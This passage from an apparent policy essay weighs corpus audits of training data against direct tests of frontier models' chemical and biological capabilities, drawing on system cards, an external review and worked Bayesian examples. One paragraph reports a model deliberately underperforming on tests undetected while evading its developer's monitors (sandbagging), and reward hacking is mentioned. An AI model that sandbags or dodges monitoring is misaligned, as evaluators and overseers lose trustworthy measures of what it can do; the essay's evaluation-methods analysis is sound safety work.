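There are at least three possible explanations. The agents may have found the pattern independently, which is plausible because they were searching the kind of data that contains it. Anthropic's scientists may have steered them towards it, with or without knowing about the Copenhagen work. Or the unpublished work may have reached the model through its training data, which Anthropic denies. For an auditor, independent discovery would be evidence that models can derive results missing from their corpus, while exposure in training would mean only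 that the audited corpus was incomplete. Outsiders can't tell which happened because they don't have the training data or a full record of the agents' instructions.

Unlike most auditors, the Copenhagen team has the exact text it shared. If Anthropic let an independent auditor search all of Claude's training data for distinctive sentences from those conversations, a match would show the denial was wrong. Finding no match would support the denial, although the search could miss a paraphrase. A membership test would be less intrusive because it requires only the model's token probabilities. For comparison, the team could use similar drafts it never shared. But if the test were no more sensitive than it was for scientific papers, it would probably miss the conversations even if Claude had trained on them.

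## Audits compared with direct tests of the model

An outsider who cannot find out what a model was trained on may still be able to test what it can do. A test doesn't require a complete corpus or a good search of it, so it is fair to ask what an audit adds to testing.

### How tests and audits go wrong

A direct test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, while an audit aims at an upper bound, which holds only if all four premises of the absence argument are true. Both usually err by making the model look less capable than it is, which happens when a test is weak or an audit's search misses documents. These causes differ, so comparing the two results can expose mistakes in either.

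| | The model passes the test | The model fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds relevant text | The model has the knowledge | The model never learned the text, or the test failed to bring the knowledge out |
| The search finds nothing | At least one premise of the absence argument is false | The model probably lacks the knowledge, unless both methods missed it |

If a model gives correct answers that it could not have guessed, that result stands even if a search of the training corpus finds nothing on the subject. An audit is more useful when the model fails. If the corpus has thousands of documents on a subject and the model still scores at chance, the testers should check for refusals and poor prompts before concluding that the model knows nothing about it.

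A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports no sandbagging in the company's monitoring of internal use. Sandbagging can't defeat a corpus audit, because the model's behavior doesn't change the documents. As models get better at hiding what they can do, this may become the best reason to audit a model's corpus even when the model can be tested directly.

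Direct tests can measure how often a model refuses requests, which a search of its pretraining data can't. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares several versions of one underlying model with different safeguards. An early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening, which was run with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. A search of the pretraining corpus would have given the same result for both versions.

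Testers can also make a test more informative by using results that are absent from the training corpus. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test built on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it supports a given hypothesis. A model that does well is probably not reciting an answer from its training data, unless the academics had discussed the results with a chatbot whose developer trains on conversations. But 21 results are too few for a precise score, because a model that guessed at random would often score ten percentage points above or below 50 percent.

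### How developers answer the chemistry and biology question

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, defines these assessments as procedures that developers carry out on the model, so a corpus audit would not count as one.

Anthropic follows this practice in its September card for Mythos 5.1, which covers two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons.

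Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has reached CB-1. It treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had, because the model is generally more capable than earlier ones it already treated that way. Anthropic therefore doesn't need an upper bound at that level. It does claim one at CB-2, saying that Mythos 5.1 does not reach that level and citing the model's weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only experts would catch.

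The evidence comes from people working with the model and from automated tests. Because refusals lowered some scores, Anthropic ran several tests on an earlier version without the usual safeguards. On a set of virology questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221.

All the automated tests were in biology, so the evidence on chemistry came from human experts. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert. A third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The ratings may differ partly because the experts used the model differently. Anthropic's science fellows found that they needed their expertise to phrase questions that elicited useful information.

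None of the evidence that Anthropic lists for these two judgements comes from the training data. The card describes that data in a single paragraph, which mentions "deduplication and classification" among the filtering methods but not what the classifiers removed. The card's "Training data review" section is part of the alignment assessment, and its headings concern behaviour such as lying and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). Anthropic evidently finds it worthwhile to inspect training data for such behaviour, so it would be reasonable to ask it to inspect the data for hazardous knowledge too.

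Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the card's account of training. He agreed that the model falls short of CB-2 but wanted to know what score would have met that threshold.

OpenAI also relies on tests. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) organizes the biology and chemistry section by the evaluations used for each capability level, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models received a "High" rating. OpenAI's descriptions of its data have become shorter. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) named the public internet, partners, users and human trainers as sources, but the data section of the GPT-6 Astra card names none.

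OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss to remove hazardous biology, reusing filters from GPT-4o. This made gpt-oss the case in which OpenAI could most easily have used an absence argument, but it still based its finding that the model was below "High" on tests, including tests of the adversarially trained copy.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page likewise directs readers to the results of evaluations.

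Reflection's report on Beam gives outsiders a little of both kinds of evidence. Reflection took care to keep valuable science and mathematics text in the pretraining data and added specialist science material in midtraining. Beam should therefore know a fair amount of chemistry, according to the presence argument, and its score of 62.4 percent on the chemistry part of WMDP is consistent with that. But WMDP measures knowledge, not operational ability, and the score applies only to the released version. Reflection found that Beam's capabilities kept improving as it used more computation for reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau.

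Tests are moving away from measuring knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biology and chemistry tests. One is called "Biorisk knowledge", and most of the others involve laboratory protocols, troubleshooting or predicting how biological systems behave. A corpus search is a poor guide to these abilities, and a worse one to CB-2, which concerns weapons that nobody has yet described. Audits are likely to be more useful for small or heavily filtered models, which may lack the basic knowledge.

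### What outside reviewers asked for

In 2025 OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review its methods for testing gpt-oss before release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published review. METR made 17 recommendations, seven of them on elicitation and six on additional tests. It marked six as urgent:

- check the robustness of ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols
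- train the model on biology data more like that test
- show how scores change as the model gets more computation to answer
- state what computing power, skill and data the imagined attacker has
- separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability
- explain what would make OpenAI classify a model as "High"

ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3, an earlier model close to the "High" threshold, had not beaten experts. An early version of the test overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and tested all the models again. Direct tests can therefore also overestimate what a model can do, and a judgement that depends on one of them can be fragile.

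METR considers the first five requests met and the last only partly met. OpenAI told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share the thresholds or the reasons for them, so outsiders can see the scores but can't check whether they justify the conclusion.

None of the six urgent requests was for an audit of the pretraining data. OpenAI had limited the review to elicitation and tests, and to changes it could make within 14 business days, so an audit would probably have been out of scope. The materials it first gave METR described the adversarial fine-tuning data in detail but included nothing on the pretraining corpus.

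*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) makes much the same requests, urging Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with people and conduct independent risk assessments.

### Combining an audit with a test

An evaluator who has both an audit and a test can combine them with Bayes' rule. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose audits of 1,000 models find nothing but leave a 10 percent chance that each model has learned a certain piece of hazardous chemistry. A test detects the knowledge in 80 percent of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of those that don't.

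| | Have the knowledge | Lack it | Share that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the audit | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Negative test | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Positive test | 80 | 45 | 64% |

A negative result therefore lowers the chance that the model has the capability from 10 percent to about 2.3 percent (20/875). Without the audit, an evaluator who started at 50 percent would still put the chance at about 17 percent after the same result.

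The calculation assumes that the test works as well on models the audit wrongly cleared as on models in general. That assumption fails if the audit and the test miss the same things. Suppose the auditor searched for a list of chemical names, and the test questions came from the same list. A model might have learned the chemistry from pages that use other names and describe other routes to the same result. The search would miss those pages, and the test wouldn't cover what the model learned from them. The test would then flag such a model only 5 percent of the time, which is its false alarm rate.

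Let *b* be the share of the 100 knowledgeable models that are in the blind spot. The chance that a knowledgeable model gets a negative result is then

*q* = 0.95*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*)

and the chance that a model with a negative result has the knowledge is 0.1*q*/(0.1*q* + 0.855).

| Share in the blind spot (*b*) | Chance of knowledge after a negative test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
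| 75% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 10% |

In the last row the test has added nothing.

The audit itself makes *b* larger, because a thorough search for the listed names leaves behind mostly models that a test based on the same names can't catch. Suppose only one in ten knowledgeable models learned the chemistry entirely under unlisted names, and the search catches 95 percent of the others. Of every 1,000 knowledgeable models, 45 with listed names and 100 with unlisted names would pass the audit, so *b* is 100/145, or 69 percent. A negative test then lowers the chance that the model knows the chemistry only from 10 percent to 7.7 percent.

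Repeating the test doesn't help much either, because the second run misses the same things. It would be better for different people to write a second test without seeing the auditor's list, perhaps starting from tasks instead of names, or from sources in other languages. If the second test were independent and just as accurate, another negative result would lower the 2.3 percent to about 0.5 percent.

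The 10 percent is the least certain number. If an auditor is 90 percent sure of each premise, as in the earlier calculation, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one is false. To get 10 percent, the auditor must assume that the model has the knowledge in about 29 percent of the cases where a premise is false, and little data supports any such figure.

### What an audit report would have to state

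A reader can check an upper bound only if the audit report specifies what it covers. Suppose an auditor claims that a model can't state from memory any of the 200 facts on a confidential list. The examples in the table are again invented.

| What to state | Example | How a reviewer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | 15.0 of 15.2 trillion tokens, from every stage of training, with the missing sources named | Compare the totals with the training logs |
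| Recall of the search | 91 percent overall, 70 percent in the worst language | Run the search on relevant documents that the auditor has never seen |
| Model and tools covered | One version of the weights, with written reasoning but no search tool or supplied documents | Compare a digital fingerprint of the weights file |
| Later training excluded | The claim lapses after any further training | Check whether the model in use has the same fingerprint |

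Besides the figure for the worst language, the report should describe the documents that the auditor used to estimate recall, and who chose them.

A corpus audit doesn't cover later training, which is a severe limit for downloadable models. METR points out that OpenAI's threat model for gpt-oss left out a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then releases the new weights for others to build on. An audit of the original corpus would not cover the retrained model either. If a model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can at least repeat the audit whenever it trains the model further.

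These four items cover three of the absence argument's premises. The fourth premise is that the model can't derive the facts from the remaining text, and a reviewer can't confirm this by rerunning the search. The report could name the specialists who judged that nobody could estimate or infer the 200 facts, and give their reasons. Other specialists could then look for a derivation the first group missed, and testers could ask the model the 200 questions with plenty of time to reason.

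The auditor should also decide before searching what would count against the claim. If a search returns 12 documents and the auditor decides only afterwards that all 12 are harmless, a reader can't tell whether 50 would have changed the conclusion. METR similarly says that developers would ideally publish test thresholds beforehand and not revise them for each new model. An auditor could give this rule, the list of facts and the search terms to a third party before starting. That would keep the hazardous details private and still let someone check that the rule hadn't changed.
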